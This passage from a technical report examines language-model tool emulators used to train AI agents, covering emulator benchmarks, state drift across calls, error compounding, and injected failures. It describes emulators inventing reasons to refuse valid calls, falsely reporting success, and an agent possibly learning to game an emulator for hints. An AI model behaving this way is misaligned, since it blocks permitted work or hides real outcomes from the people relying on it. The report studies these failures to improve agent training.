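| Model | Tool calls | Web search | Terminal | Software engineering | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 37.3 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9 | 29.3 | 57.5 | 64.6 | 57.8 |
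| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.9 | 35.1 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 35B | 57.9 | 26.0 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35B | 64.8 | 36.7 | 54.0 | 65.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 397B | 68.3 | 30.8 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 54.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B | 68.2 | 37.8 | 57.7 | 68.5 | 58.7 |

Web search is the hardest environment, and no model scored above 38. The best scores were 54.7 for web browsing, 61.7 for Android phones and 70.2 for desktop computers. Search is hard partly because models lack knowledge of current web pages, and partly because it is hard to predict from a query alone which pages a search engine will return. Missing information therefore explains some of the low score, as it did for MIRAGE without source code. By contrast, Li and colleagues cite single-step accuracy of about 99% for models trained on text games such as ALFWorld, where fixed rules and short descriptions leave little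 to invent.

The trained 397B model has the highest mean, but its lead over GPT-5.4 is less than half a point. Training also rewarded both Qwen-AgentWorld models for the same five qualities the benchmark scores, which may have helped them. On tool calls, the environment closest to this report's subject, training raised the smaller model's score by 7 points and didn't change the larger model's. Newer general models weren't reliably better either. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 15 points below Opus 4.6.

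To check the judge, GPT-5.2, the developers had Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeat the scoring. The three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But their scores differed, with GPT-5.2 the strictest and Gemini 3 Flash the most lenient. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that one model emulates better than another, at least when the gap is large, but poor evidence of how good either is in absolute terms.

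All three judges also rated the models highest on format and consistency and lowest on factuality. The smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model still scored 2.26 out of 5 on factuality at the end of training. This fits the results from Firefly and MIRAGE. Current emulators mostly avoid the first kind of error in the table at the start of this section, and their main remaining error is inventing facts that a source contradicts.

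The developers added a separate test that replaces most of the judging with programs, each of which checks one property of a response, such as whether it follows a special instruction, reproduces an error or reflects an earlier change. GPT-5.4 scored highest with 72.9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 70.7% and then Claude Sonnet 4.6. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model is fourth in the paper's table with 67.1%, although the paper's text ranks it second.

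This test also changes which environments look hard. Opus 4.6 passed 77.6% of the checks on web search and 54.4% on software engineering, whereas its judged score was higher on software engineering. The programs check narrower details that the prompt determines, and a search emulator does well on these. They don't require it to return the pages a real search engine would.

None of these scores reflects how much a mistake matters to the agent's task. *Gecko* (2026), which lets agents try out tool calls in an emulated environment before making real ones, tested this indirectly. A model judge decided whether an agent had completed its task, once from a record with real tool responses and once from a record with emulated ones. The judge recognised 96.7% of the successes with real responses and 91.3% with emulated ones, and it recognised 87.5% of the failures in both cases.

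By this measure, the emulated responses did limited damage, although the share of successes that the judge missed rose from 3.3% to 8.7%. The comparison has an advantage over the other measures because it ignores harmless inventions, such as a wrong street address in a task about changing seats. But the judge can reach the right verdict from a record full of wrong prices if they don't affect whether the task succeeded, and an agent that trains on the same record would still learn from the wrong prices.

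## What happens to state over a series of calls?

Most tests of emulators score one response at a time, given a correct history. In a training run, the history instead contains the emulator's own earlier responses, and each new response has to agree with them and with every change the agent has made. State drift is the growing mismatch between the state that earlier calls imply and the state that later responses reflect.

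### A cancelled reservation that comes back

Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight to Seattle and look for a later one. The agent makes seven calls.

| Call | Emulator's response | Active reservations in a real database |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `list_reservations("u_4471")` | R10418, Boston to Denver, 14 May; R10391, Denver to Seattle, 20 May | R10418, R10391 |
| 2. `cancel_reservation("R10391")` | "Cancelled. Refund: $160" | R10418 |
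| 3 to 6. Four flight searches | Four long lists of flights | R10418 |
| 7. `list_reservations("u_4471")` | R10418 and R10391, exactly as in call 1 | R10418 |

A real tool would look up the reservations at call 7 and find one, but the emulator has no stored record and must infer from the conversation which reservations still exist. Call 7 is identical to call 1, and the emulator could copy its response to call 1, which is still in the prompt. The cancellation appears in only one line, followed by four long lists.

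This mistake penalises careful agents. An agent that checks its work sees the Seattle flight again and either cancels it a second time or tells the customer that the cancellation failed. An agent that skips the check finishes sooner and may receive the full reward. If this happens often, reinforcement learning will teach the agent not to check.

### Predicting from a partial view

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of problem partially observable, because the state determines what happens next but the predictor sees only some of its effects. With the belief state $b_t(s)$, the probability of each possible state given the history, the probability of a response $o$ is

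$$\Pr(o \mid h_t, a_t) = \sum_s b_t(s)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{call } a_t \text{ in state } s \text{ returns } o],$$

where the term in brackets counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if not. An ideal emulator would draw its responses from this distribution.

Such an emulator would never contradict itself. Once it returns a response saying that a flight has two free seats, $b_t$ excludes every state with a different number, and later responses must fit the remaining states.

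The formula also separates missing information from mistakes in reasoning, which look alike. If the history never lists the customer's cards, $b_t$ stays divided between states where the payment ID is valid and states where it isn't. But after the cancellation, nearly all of the probability is on states where R10391 is inactive, so an emulator that lists the reservation anyway has made a mistake in reasoning.

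A language model has to reconstruct $b_t$ from the text at every call, and some of the state never appears there. For example, cancelling the Seattle flight also frees a seat, but the response to call 2 doesn't include this change.

Developers sometimes shorten the history as well. The emulator in *Simulate to Generalize* receives only earlier calls to the same application, which keeps prompts short and speeds up the process. For example, a flight cancelled in a travel application might also need to be removed from a calendar application, but the emulator has no record of the cancellation when it responds to calendar calls, although the task description may hint at it.

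To measure what the history contributes, the same project built a second emulator that saw only the specification and the arguments of each call. It generated a new set of training data with this emulator and fine-tuned seven models on each set. The models trained with the full emulator did better in all 28 comparisons, by 3 to 27 percentage points. Consistent state therefore helps the agents that learn from it, but the experiment only compares emulators with and without the history, and doesn't show how much drift remained.

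### How errors add up

*SynthTools* found about 94% of its emulator's responses correct. If each response independently has that probability of being correct, a sequence of $n$ calls has no errors with probability $0.94^n$, which is 0.54 for 10 calls and 0.29 for 20.

Independence is a strong assumption because errors tend to cluster. Suppose 30% of tasks use only tools that the emulator gets right 80% of the time, and the other 70% use only tools that it always gets right. Average accuracy is still 94%, but now 73% of ten-call sequences are free of errors, and nearly nine in ten of the sequences that use the tools it sometimes gets wrong contain at least one error.

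The calculation also counts only the first error in each sequence. Later responses build on that error, so the 46% of sequences with an error may contain several. The calculation treats all calls as equally hard, but the emulator in *Simulate to Generalize* did worse on reads that depended on an earlier write. A task with many changes to state should therefore go wrong sooner than we would expect from the average.

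An error matters for training only if it affects the reward. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits the size of that effect based on the total-variation distance between the emulator's and the real tool's response distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If the real tool would return one fixed response, it is the probability that the emulator returns something else.

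Let $e$ be the largest such distance at any call, $H$ the number of calls, and let the reward for the whole attempt lie between 0 and 1. Imagine running the same agent with the real tool and with the emulator. While the two histories are identical, the agent chooses its next call in the same way, and it is possible to pair up the random draws so that the next responses match with probability at least $1-e$. After $H$ calls the histories are still identical with probability at least $(1-e)^H$. Identical histories earn the same reward, and different ones can differ by at most 1. The expected rewards therefore satisfy

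$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{emulated}}| \le 1 - (1-e)^H \le He.$$

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves the simpler bound, capped at 1, by adding up the possible error at each step. The tighter expression in the middle follows from *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024), which tracks how much the two distributions still overlap. With $e = 0.06$ and $H = 10$, the simpler bound is 0.60 and the tighter one is 0.46, the same as the share of ten-call sequences with an error in the earlier calculation.

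These numbers depend on several conditions that are easy to overlook:

- The distance must be at most $e$ for every history the agent can reach, and published accuracy figures are averages. For a tool with 80% accuracy, the tighter bound over ten calls is 0.89, which rules out very little. Training also changes which calls an agent makes, so an average measured with one agent may not hold for the next.
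- The reward comes once, at the end. If every call could earn a reward of up to 1, the bound in Lobel and Parr's paper would be $eH(H-1)/2$, which grows with the square of the number of calls. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this growth as the reason some researchers keep rollouts in learned models to fewer than ten steps. A developer can't shorten a booking task in that way if it takes 20 calls to finish.
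- The same reward function scores both runs. If a language model judges the emulated attempts, Lee and colleagues add the judge's error to the bound.
- The agent is the same in both runs. Training raises a different question, namely how much worse the agent that does best in the emulator is with real tools than the best possible agent. Lobel and Parr show that this gap can be twice as large. In the example that is 0.92 on a scale that ends at 1.

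The bound is also a worst case. Lobel and Parr prove that their bound can't be improved in general. Their proof constructs a process in which every error is permanent because the model has a small probability of entering a state without reward, which it never leaves. A lost reservation that the agent can't restore resembles this case, but an invented detail that doesn't affect the reward does not. The lemma therefore shows how small errors could ruin a long task, but it can't be used to predict whether training will fail.

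### EnvSimBench

Liu and colleagues tested how well language models compute the effect of a single call on stored state. They built their benchmark, EnvSimBench, from simulated services that run as Python programs. An agent based on GPT-4o-mini made up to 30 calls in each of 191 services, and a program recorded each call, its response, and the state before and after. The researchers selected 400 of these records, covering 167 services.

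For each sample, the model receives the complete state before the call, the call itself and the code of the tool. It has to return a response and a list of changes to the state, each of which adds, modifies or deletes one item. A program applies the changes to the old state. Two measures then compare the results with what the Python program produced:

- Feedback match is the share of samples in which the response is exactly the same text.
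- Config match is the share in which the resulting state is exactly the same.

EnvSimBench gives the model an easier task than most emulators have, because the model doesn't have to infer anything from a conversation. The prompt determines the right response and the right new state, except for values such as the time. Each sample also starts from the true state, so one mistake can't cause another. The benchmark therefore tests the single step that an emulator would have to repeat correctly to avoid drift, but doesn't measure drift directly.

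Seven general models took the test with reasoning off. In the table, "no change" covers the 100 samples in which the call failed or only read data, and "change" covers the 300 in which the state had to change. The last column gives the config match on those 300 samples in a later run with reasoning on.

| Model | Config match, no change | Config match, change | Feedback match, change | Config match, change, with reasoning |
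|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 10.0% | 68.7% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 397B | 100% | 23.0% | 64.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 22.7% | 75.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100% | 22.7% | 72.7% | 24.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 17.3% | 12.0% | 19.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 22.7% | 21.3% | 22.3% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 21.3% | 81.7% | 22.0% |

Config match is nearly perfect on samples where nothing changes, but a program that always returned an empty list of changes would score 100% on them. Many of the models returned an empty list even when there were five or more changes.

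When the state does change, config match falls to between 10% and 23%. On the 50 samples with exactly five changes, no model got more than two right (4%). Even the small model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned for this task got only 2% of them right.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 scored low on feedback for a different reason. Both often returned only the message, such as "Security not found", without the field names that the program puts around it. Exact matching rejects this, although an agent would learn much the same from it.

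### Right response, wrong state

One sample is a call to `verify_otp`, which checks a one-time password. The code updates five fields in three parts of the state. Six of the seven models returned exactly the right response, but none of them produced the right state. Three left out the same two fields, a timestamp and a marker that apparently records whether the user has been verified. Qwen3.5 included all five fields and got four values right, but its timestamp was 34 seconds off.

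If an emulator stores such a state and uses it for the next call, the agent first reads that the password was correct and may then learn that the user isn't verified, which it had no way to predict. Liu and colleagues report that, on samples with three or more changes, 50% to 64% of the wrong states came with a right response for the four models that usually matched the response format (DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

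Their own tables imply that a higher share of wrong states came with a right response. GLM-5 got 198 responses and 42 states right on the 250 samples with at least three changes. At least 156 right responses therefore came with a wrong state, which is 75% of its 208 wrong states. The same calculation gives a minimum of 61% for Gemini, 64% for DeepSeek and 69% for GPT-5.4.

Liu and colleagues say these hidden errors silently corrupt the training signal. That is plausible for an emulator that carries its predicted state forward, but they infer the damage, since the benchmark doesn't train an agent. An emulator that works only from the conversation doesn't store its predicted state, so it infers the state again at each call, with the same risk of error.

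### How much of the decline survives

Some features of the test could have caused these low scores even if the models have no real weakness. The most obvious is that reasoning mode was off, since working through code takes several steps. When Liu and colleagues turned it on, config match on state-changing samples rose from 10% to 19% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 17% to 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It barely changed for the other five models, and the best score was still below 25%. They report only the combined result for all state-changing samples, so reasoning may have helped at some numbers of changes and not at others.

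Small samples are a more serious problem for part of the result. The original set has 50 samples at each count from three to six changes, but only four to six at 9, 11 and 12 changes, where one sample shifts the score by about 17 to 25 points. Liu and colleagues therefore built a second set of 1,300 samples, 100 at each count from 0 to 12. The table gives the range of config match across the seven models.

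| Changes to the state | Original samples | Original config match | Larger set (100 samples each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7 | 16 | 6–50% | 6–24% |
| 8 to 12 | 4 to 11 at each count | 0–25% | 0–10% |

The larger set confirms the low scores at five or more changes. Gemini's estimated score at five changes is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 10%. But the samples may be less varied than expected for a set this size. At three changes, DeepSeek got all 100 responses right and all 100 states wrong, which would be surprising unless many samples had something in common.

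The test is unfair on clock-generated values, because a model can't know the exact second at which the Python program ran and can match a timestamp only by luck. Among samples with at least three changes, timestamps and similar values appear in 23% to 28% of the wrong states for the six models with published figures. Leaving those samples out raises config match from about 8–19% to about 10–25%. Counting them all as correct would raise it to only about 30–42%, so most of the failures have other causes.

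One of these causes is side effects. In a call to `return_equipment`, the code updates four fields and creates a log record whose key depends on the time. Only GPT-5.4 got all four fields right, but it invented a different key for the record. In failed samples that required a new item in the state, the models left it out 68% to 79% of the time. Some of these omissions are harmless, such as a log that no later call reads, but config match counts them the same as a missing refund, so it overstates the practical damage.

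All-or-nothing scoring also makes longer lists harder, because a single wrong change fails the whole sample. Gemini got 81% of one-change samples right in the larger set. If each additional change were equally difficult and independent, it would have got about 35% right at five changes. It got 5%, so strict scoring explains only part of the decline.

However, the number of changes isn't the underlying difficulty. Scores partly recover at seven changes. Liu and colleagues looked at the 15 samples with seven or more changes that at least one model got right, and in each sample the changes repeat one simple pattern. One call blocks a property from 1 to 10 May, which adds ten nearly identical calendar entries. Others overwrite the fields of a single record with values from their own arguments.

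Cancelling a flight might change the reservation's status, free a seat, create a refund and write a log entry. Each of these follows a different rule, and most of the values don't appear in the call. The evidence suggests that models do worse on calls with several different effects, but not that there is a fixed limit at five changes. Liu and colleagues call this decline a "state-change cliff", although the biggest drop in percentage points in their larger set is between one change and two.

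### Why this is compatible with 94%

The config match of around 20% in EnvSimBench is far below the 94% accuracy in *SynthTools*, but the two figures measure different things. *SynthTools* checked whether the response was right, given a record of the current state, and accepted different wording. EnvSimBench requires the complete new state to match exactly. Even within EnvSimBench, GLM-5 got 82% of responses but only 21% of states exactly right on calls that changed the state.

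An emulator can correctly respond "Your reservation has been cancelled" even if it has failed to record the refund, the freed seat and the log entry. The *SynthTools* emulator could pass its tests without listing those effects. Many of its test calls were also malformed or broke a rule. Such calls should not change the state, and the models tested in EnvSimBench handled that case almost perfectly.

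The difference matters for the 54% figure, which assumes the emulator starts every call from the right state. Suppose instead that it keeps its own record and updates it correctly one time in five. After three changes, the record would be completely correct in fewer than 1% of sessions. More sessions than that could still succeed, because most of the mistakes might never affect the task. But accuracy on single responses is a poor guide to long tasks that change a lot of data, and a better guide to tasks that mostly read it.

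### Keeping state outside the conversation

The most direct remedy is to give the emulator the current state at every call. It then predicts from $(s_t, a_t)$ instead of $(h_t, a_t)$, so it can't overlook a cancellation made six calls earlier. EnvSimBench provides the state in every sample, so it can't measure how much explicit state helps compared with history alone.

The remedy has limits, because models sometimes ignore the state they are given. In one EnvSimBench sample, the prompt listed a task as "in progress" and the agent marked it as completed, but DeepSeek-V3.2 returned an error because the task was supposedly already complete. Size is another constraint. The airline database in τ-bench has 2,000 reservations, so a developer would have to select the relevant records before each call, and an emulator can't account for a record that was left out.

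The stored state can also differ from what the agent sees. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025) separates the two for web pages and phone screens. The full page is the state, and the agent observes only part of it. Either a language model or a fixed rule computes the next state. Scrolling, for instance, changes which part is visible but not the page itself, so a rule can handle it without the risk of a model changing the text.

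Someone or something still has to update the state after each call. An emulator could write out the whole new state, but then it would have to copy everything that stayed the same. If it copied each of 2,000 reservations correctly with a probability of 99.99%, there would still be an 18% chance of damaging at least one of them at every call. Predicting only the changes avoids this. For the cancellation, the emulator would return something like this:

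- set the status of R10391 to "cancelled"
- raise the number of free seats on the Seattle flight from 4 to 5
- add a refund of $160

A program applies these changes and leaves the rest untouched. It can also check them, for example by rejecting a change to a reservation that doesn't exist or a successful cancellation with an empty list of changes. It can't easily detect that the emulator left out the seat, and EnvSimBench suggests that omissions of this kind are common. But once a change is in the record, it stays there. At call 7, the program can supply the stored status of R10391, so the emulator no longer needs to find the cancellation in the conversation.

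*Simulate to Generalize* keeps the state in the conversation and checks each response against it. A program tests the format, and a language model looks for contradictions with earlier calls. If either finds a problem, the emulator tries again. In one half of the project, 3.9% of about 154,000 calls led to a retry. The same model writes and checks the responses, so it may well miss the contradictions it tends to create.

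Running tools as real code on a database does the most to keep state consistent across calls. In *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) treat every tool as an operation that reads from or writes to a database. They collected more than 30,000 APIs, grouped them into over 1,000 domains, and generated a database structure for each domain and Python code for each tool. For example, after a cancellation, the database holds the new status, and every later read returns it.

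The database also allows a more reliable check of the agent's work. Fang and colleagues keep a trajectory only if the final database matches the expected one. For tasks that only read data, they instead require the agent to have made exactly the expected calls. An agent can recover from an error and still pass the database check. A language model judging the transcript would have to infer the final state, with the same risk of drift as the emulator.

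Generated code can still be wrong. If it fails to free a seat, it will fail every time, but that bug is at least easier to find and fix than an emulator error that appears in only some rollouts. Fang and colleagues manually compared their code for the τ-bench domains with the official version and found the two highly consistent, but they give no error rate, and those domains are well documented. For web search and other tools that are hard to write as code, a developer can keep the facts in a store and let a language model write only the text around them.

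## Do emulators report success too often?

When an agent submits a payment ID that doesn't exist, a real booking tool returns an error, but an emulator might confirm the booking. Success bias is the tendency to report success where the real tool would return an error. Over-rejection is the opposite mistake, refusing a call that the real tool would accept. *SynthTools* sorted its emulator's mistakes and found over-rejection almost six times as common as success bias, even though there are good reasons to expect success bias.

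### Why success bias seems likely

Researchers usually prompt emulators to return a result. Li and colleagues ask for "reasonable results" in their prompt for airline and retail tasks, and when the agent requests a customer's details, the obvious reasonable result is a customer profile. The emulator invented one for nina_cho_7712, for example. That customer may well have existed, since the conversation already mentioned a reservation, but the same instructions would have applied if the agent had made up the ID.

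A call such as `cancel_reservation("R10391")` also assumes that the reservation exists, is still active and belongs to this customer. A database checks each of these assumptions, while a language model continues the text, where a confident request is often followed by a response that accepts its assumptions.

Training data can add to the problem. *Qwen-AgentWorld* skips turns in which an agent is stuck in a cycle of garbled output, errors and retries. It also drops recordings of phones, browsers and desktops that contain web errors or CAPTCHAs, and recordings in which the agent calls a tool that isn't on its list. This filtering is sensible because a random web error doesn't show the effect of the agent's last action, but it leaves fewer failures in the training data than a real user would encounter. However, the paper also collects public logs, partly because they contain rare API errors,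 so the net effect is unclear.

### Failures that schemas leave out

Most errors in a schema concern invalid arguments. *SynthTools* documents six errors for its option-pricing tool, all of them for invalid arguments. It documents four for a tool that checks the quality of product photos, including an image that can't be loaded and a general technical failure. Neither schema includes an error for a rate limit or an expired login.

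| Failure | What the agent receives | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | No response, or an error after a long wait | Check whether the action took effect before trying again |
| Rate limit | An error, sometimes with a waiting time | Wait, then make fewer calls |
| Expired permission | An error on a call that worked earlier | Log in again or ask the user |
| Partial result | A normal-looking list with items missing | Request the rest |
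| Stale data | A normal-looking response that is out of date | Check again before acting on it |
| Duplicate write | A second confirmation | Look up the existing records and cancel the extra one |

The last three look like successes, so counting error messages would miss them.

Duplicate writes often begin with a timeout. Suppose an airline's server completes a booking to Denver, but the response is lost on the way back. The agent tries again and books a second seat. To reproduce this, an emulator would have to keep a record of the first booking, which appears nowhere in the conversation. An emulator that infers state from the conversation alone can't do that, even if its schema includes timeout errors.

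### What the SynthTools audit found

*SynthTools* sorted the responses that its judge had marked as wrong.

| Kind of mistake | Share of mistakes |
|---|---|
| Error on a valid call (over-rejection) | 58.3% |
| Right status, wrong content | 31.5% |
| Success on an invalid call (false success) | 10.0% |

These are shares of the mistakes, so they don't show how often each kind occurs. The accuracy figures given earlier were 86.2% overall and 82.5% on valid calls. If the breakdown describes the same sample as those figures, over-rejections made up 8.0% of all responses and false successes 1.4%.

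Over-rejections, which can happen only on valid calls, made up 8.0% of the sample. Since 17.5% of valid calls went wrong, valid calls must have made up at least 8.0/17.5, or 46%, of the sample. If every response with wrong content was also on a valid call, valid calls made up 71%. The emulator therefore rejected between 11% and 18% of valid calls and reported success on about 3% to 5% of invalid ones. Over-rejection was the more common mistake even after adjusting for the numbers of valid and invalid calls.

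Mistakes on valid calls came mainly from gaps in the schemas, which the emulator had to fill. The breakdown suggests that it often filled them by inventing a reason to refuse the call, whereas an emulator biased toward success would be expected to report that the call succeeded.

The false-success rate could be higher than 5% for calls that break a rule, because the language model has to catch these itself, whereas ordinary code catches most malformed calls. The rate can't be above 16.4%, the share of rule-breaking calls that went wrong in any way.

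The judge did not have the metadata, so it would also have missed false successes, such as a seat confirmed on a full flight, and it might have counted correct refusals as mistakes. Both effects make over-rejection look more common than it is, and they apply to the calls where success bias seems most likely.

Some of the test calls were probably easier to catch than an agent's real mistakes. In one published example, the call requests a regulation with the ID `INVALID-REG-999`, and the emulator replies that the ID is invalid. An agent that gets a payment ID wrong is more likely to submit something like `card_89`, which looks like a valid one. In the published example, the error message also arrives with the status "PASS" and code 200, the standard web code for success. A program that reads only the status would count this as a false success, although an agent reading the text would learn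 that the ID was wrong.

Finally, the prompt has this emulator check every call for faults before it generates a response, so it will probably find some that aren't there. Li and colleagues' prompt has no such step beyond the format check, so the balance of mistakes could be quite different with their emulator.

The Gecko results described earlier provide some indirect evidence in the same direction. If the emulator had often reported failures as successes, the judge should have missed more failures with emulated responses than with real ones. It missed more successes with emulated responses, but not more failures.

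### Which mistake does more harm in training?

*SynthTools* describes its emulator's pattern of mistakes as favourable, because a wrong refusal triggers a retry while a false success enters the data unnoticed. This reasoning is fair for producing a dataset in which each step has a known correct call. In reinforcement learning, however, the agent makes unplanned calls, and often nothing flags a refusal as wrong.

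Suppose the agent attempts the Denver booking eight times. In six attempts it looks up the customer's cards first, and in two it guesses a payment ID that doesn't exist. With the real tool, only the six succeed. Under GRPO, each failed attempt gets an advantage of −1.73 and each successful one gets +0.58, so the agent learns to look up the cards. If the emulator accepts both guesses, all eight attempts earn the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from the group and will keep guessing.

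Now suppose that all eight attempts are correct, but the emulator wrongly rejects a call in one of them, so that attempt fails. The failed attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. If the emulator wrongly rejects all kinds of valid call equally often, the errors mostly add noise, which averages out over more attempts. But if it rejects some kinds more often, such as calls with an unusual optional argument, the agent would learn to avoid calls that work on the real tool.

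### Three separate claims

The claim that emulators report success too often could mean that they mishandle documented errors, that they never produce undocumented ones, or that they produce errors at unrealistic rates. The evidence for these three claims differs a good deal.

The *SynthTools* audit tests the first claim directly. Its emulator mishandles documented errors, but false successes are among its less common mistakes.

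The audit can't test the claim about undocumented errors, because the judge uses the schema as its standard. If the emulator had returned a realistic rate-limit error on a valid call, the judge would probably have marked it as an over-rejection. A developer who filters tools or responses by the judge's verdicts therefore selects against realistic errors like this one. The "never" in the claim is likely too strong, since an emulator that invents reasons to refuse will sometimes invent a plausible one. The main support for the claim comes from the content of the prompts. When a schema lists only argument errors, little in the prompt would lead the emulator to return a timeout.

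Testing the claim about rates requires a real tool to compare with, and the tools that SynthTools generated have no real counterpart. Even if the failure rates matched, the agent could learn the wrong response to failures. Suppose a real service fails on 12% of valid calls because of timeouts and rate limits, while an emulator rejects 12% of them because of rules it made up. After a timeout, the agent should check what happened and perhaps repeat the same call, but an agent trained on the emulator would learn to change the arguments.

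### Error messages that explain too much

An emulated error message can also be more helpful than the real one. Li and colleagues compared reinforcement learning in an emulated office environment with the same training in the real OfficeBench software. When an action fails, the real software returns a short, fixed message. In the case they present, the emulator's message instead identified an event that overlapped with a lunch break. The agent changed its plan and eventually earned the reward.

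This probably has more to do with the prompt than with a general habit of language models. The required response format includes an observation "explaining success or failure", so the emulator was following instructions. If the lunch break was in the calendar data supplied with the prompt, the emulator stated a true fact that the real software didn't report; otherwise, it invented an obstacle.

The case may show that explanations are a better teaching signal than a bare report of failure. An agent that only learns that its action failed has to guess why, and if all its attempts at a task fail, GRPO has no successful attempt to compare with the failures. A useful explanation lets a few attempts succeed, and the algorithm can then reinforce what those attempts did.

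The other reading is that the emulator gives the agent help it won't have in use. With the real calendar, a good agent would respond to a failure message with no explanation by looking up the day's events. If the emulator always states the conflict, the agent has no reason to learn that step. It might even learn to try things and wait for an explanation, and it could get the emulator to reveal the answer by wording its calls to invite an explanation.

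The test scores are some evidence against the second reading. After training on tasks with one application, the agent trained in the emulated environment scored 64.7% on tasks with two applications and 34.5% on tasks with three. The agent trained in the real environment scored 60.8% and 28.6%. If dependence on explanations were a serious handicap, the agent from the emulated environment should have scored lower than the other once the explanations were gone.

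However, most of the paper's scores are consistent with test sets of 51 and 55 tasks, which would make these differences about two and three tasks. The two training runs also differed in every response the agent received, not just the error messages, so the scores can't show that the explanations helped. A cleaner experiment would keep the emulator and replace only its error messages with the fixed ones from the real software.

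### Adding failures on purpose

If an emulator doesn't produce realistic failures by itself, a developer can instruct it to. *Qwen-AgentWorld* does this in plain language. The disk-full instruction described earlier also specifies what the failure leaves behind, such as a downloaded file that still appears in the installer's cache. An agent that investigates the failure can therefore find evidence consistent with it, which it couldn't do if the emulator returned only an error message.

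For tool calls, the same project starts from tasks that strong agents completed in real environments. It gives the emulator a summary of each task's hidden state, including database contents, permissions and available services. The instructions then specify which errors to inject, which results to withhold and what final state counts as success. Starting from completed tasks makes it likely that a solution exists, which matters because an agent learns little from a failure it can't get around.

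Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a software library for building agents, uses numerical settings instead. Its simulator is an experimental feature for testing agents, not training them, but the same settings would work in training. According to ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations*, a developer can specify for each tool:

- an error with a web status code and a message, or a fixed response
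- the probability that it occurs
- the arguments that trigger it
- a delay of up to 120 seconds
- a random seed, which makes the same failures occur again in a later run

In one example, an inventory tool always reports zero stock for a particular item, and for all other items it fails 20% of the time with a "service unavailable" message. The program checks these rules first and calls a language model only if none applies. Ordinary code therefore controls how often these failures occur, and the emulator can't replace them with successes.

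The program returns an injected error without calling the emulator, so presumably nothing changes in the emulated service. This reproduces a payment that failed, but not one that went through before the connection dropped, which is the case that leads to duplicate charges. To reproduce that case, the simulator would have to carry out the payment and save the result before returning the error.

When no rule applies, the ADK emulator keeps a record of the IDs that tools have created during the session. If the agent requests an order that no earlier call created, the emulator returns a not-found error. This should reduce success bias, since a made-up order number no longer produces an order. It could also cause over-rejection, because real customers have orders from before the session began. A developer can prevent this for existing records by supplying a copy of the database that contains them.

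The random seed would matter more in training than in testing. If the same timeout occurs in all eight attempts at a task, the attempts that recover get a positive advantage and those that give up get a negative one. If it occurs in only two attempts, chosen at random, part of the difference in reward is due to luck.

SafeAgent's adversarial emulator, like ToolEmu's, writes results that make a specified harm more likely. Zhou and colleagues also built a standard emulator that writes ordinary results. In their example, a user asks the agent to post the contents of a manuscript to Twitter, and the agent opens the file. The standard emulator returns a sentence about joy, while the adversarial emulator returns a text that reveals the writer's income and insults a colleague. The tool works in both cases, and the danger in the adversarial one comes from the file's content. The adversarial emulator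 therefore trains agents to be careful with what they read, but not to handle timeouts or missing data.

Its safety judge also guards against emulator mistakes. If an agent issues a command to delete every file on a computer, the emulator might reject it for lack of permission, but the judge still labels the command unsafe because its verdict doesn't depend on one emulated outcome. Neither success bias nor over-rejection can therefore make a dangerous action count as acceptable. The same approach would help with ordinary tasks wherever a developer can tell from the call alone that it was a mistake.

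Zhou and colleagues tested the trained agents on 32 risky cases that annotators had drawn from terminal commands on real systems. Across four open models, the share of safe actions rose from 28–47% to 59–72%. The comparison is with untrained models, so the gain can't be attributed to the adversarial emulator alone, because the training data also contained revised, safe actions.

### Setting failure rates from real logs

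The failure rates of 20% and 30% in ADK's examples are only illustrations. A developer with logs from the real tool could estimate the rates, but would first have to separate failures by cause. An unknown payment ID is the agent's mistake, and the emulator should return that error every time the agent makes it. A timeout comes from the service, so it makes sense to sample it at random. If a log contains $N$ calls and $n_k$ of them ended in service failure $k$, the estimated rate is

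$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{n_k}{N}.$$

Estimating how often rare failures happen requires long logs. If 300 calls contain no timeouts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Service failures tend to come in groups, because an outage affects every call for a few minutes and a rate limit depends on the number of recent calls. An emulator that sampled failures independently for each call would match the average failure rate, but immediate retries would succeed far too often.

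Logs can understate or overstate how often services fail. Many programs retry failed requests automatically and record only the final result, which hides failures. Cleaning a dataset hides them too. Qwen-AgentWorld, for example, skips error cycles. Logs may also include dead services, like many of those that StableToolBench tested. An emulator that copied the failure rate from such logs would make an agent spend much of its training on services that no longer exist.

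Even a realistic failure rate may be wrong for training. In the run of 80,000 calls described at the start, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 calls would appear about 80 times across 1,000 tasks. Most tasks would never include it, so the agent would get little practice handling it. The developer could raise the rate to 20%, but the agent might then learn to double-check everything.

It is therefore better to measure success with and without the failure, and to combine the two results using the real rate. If $p$ is the chance that an attempt includes the failure, the expected success rate is

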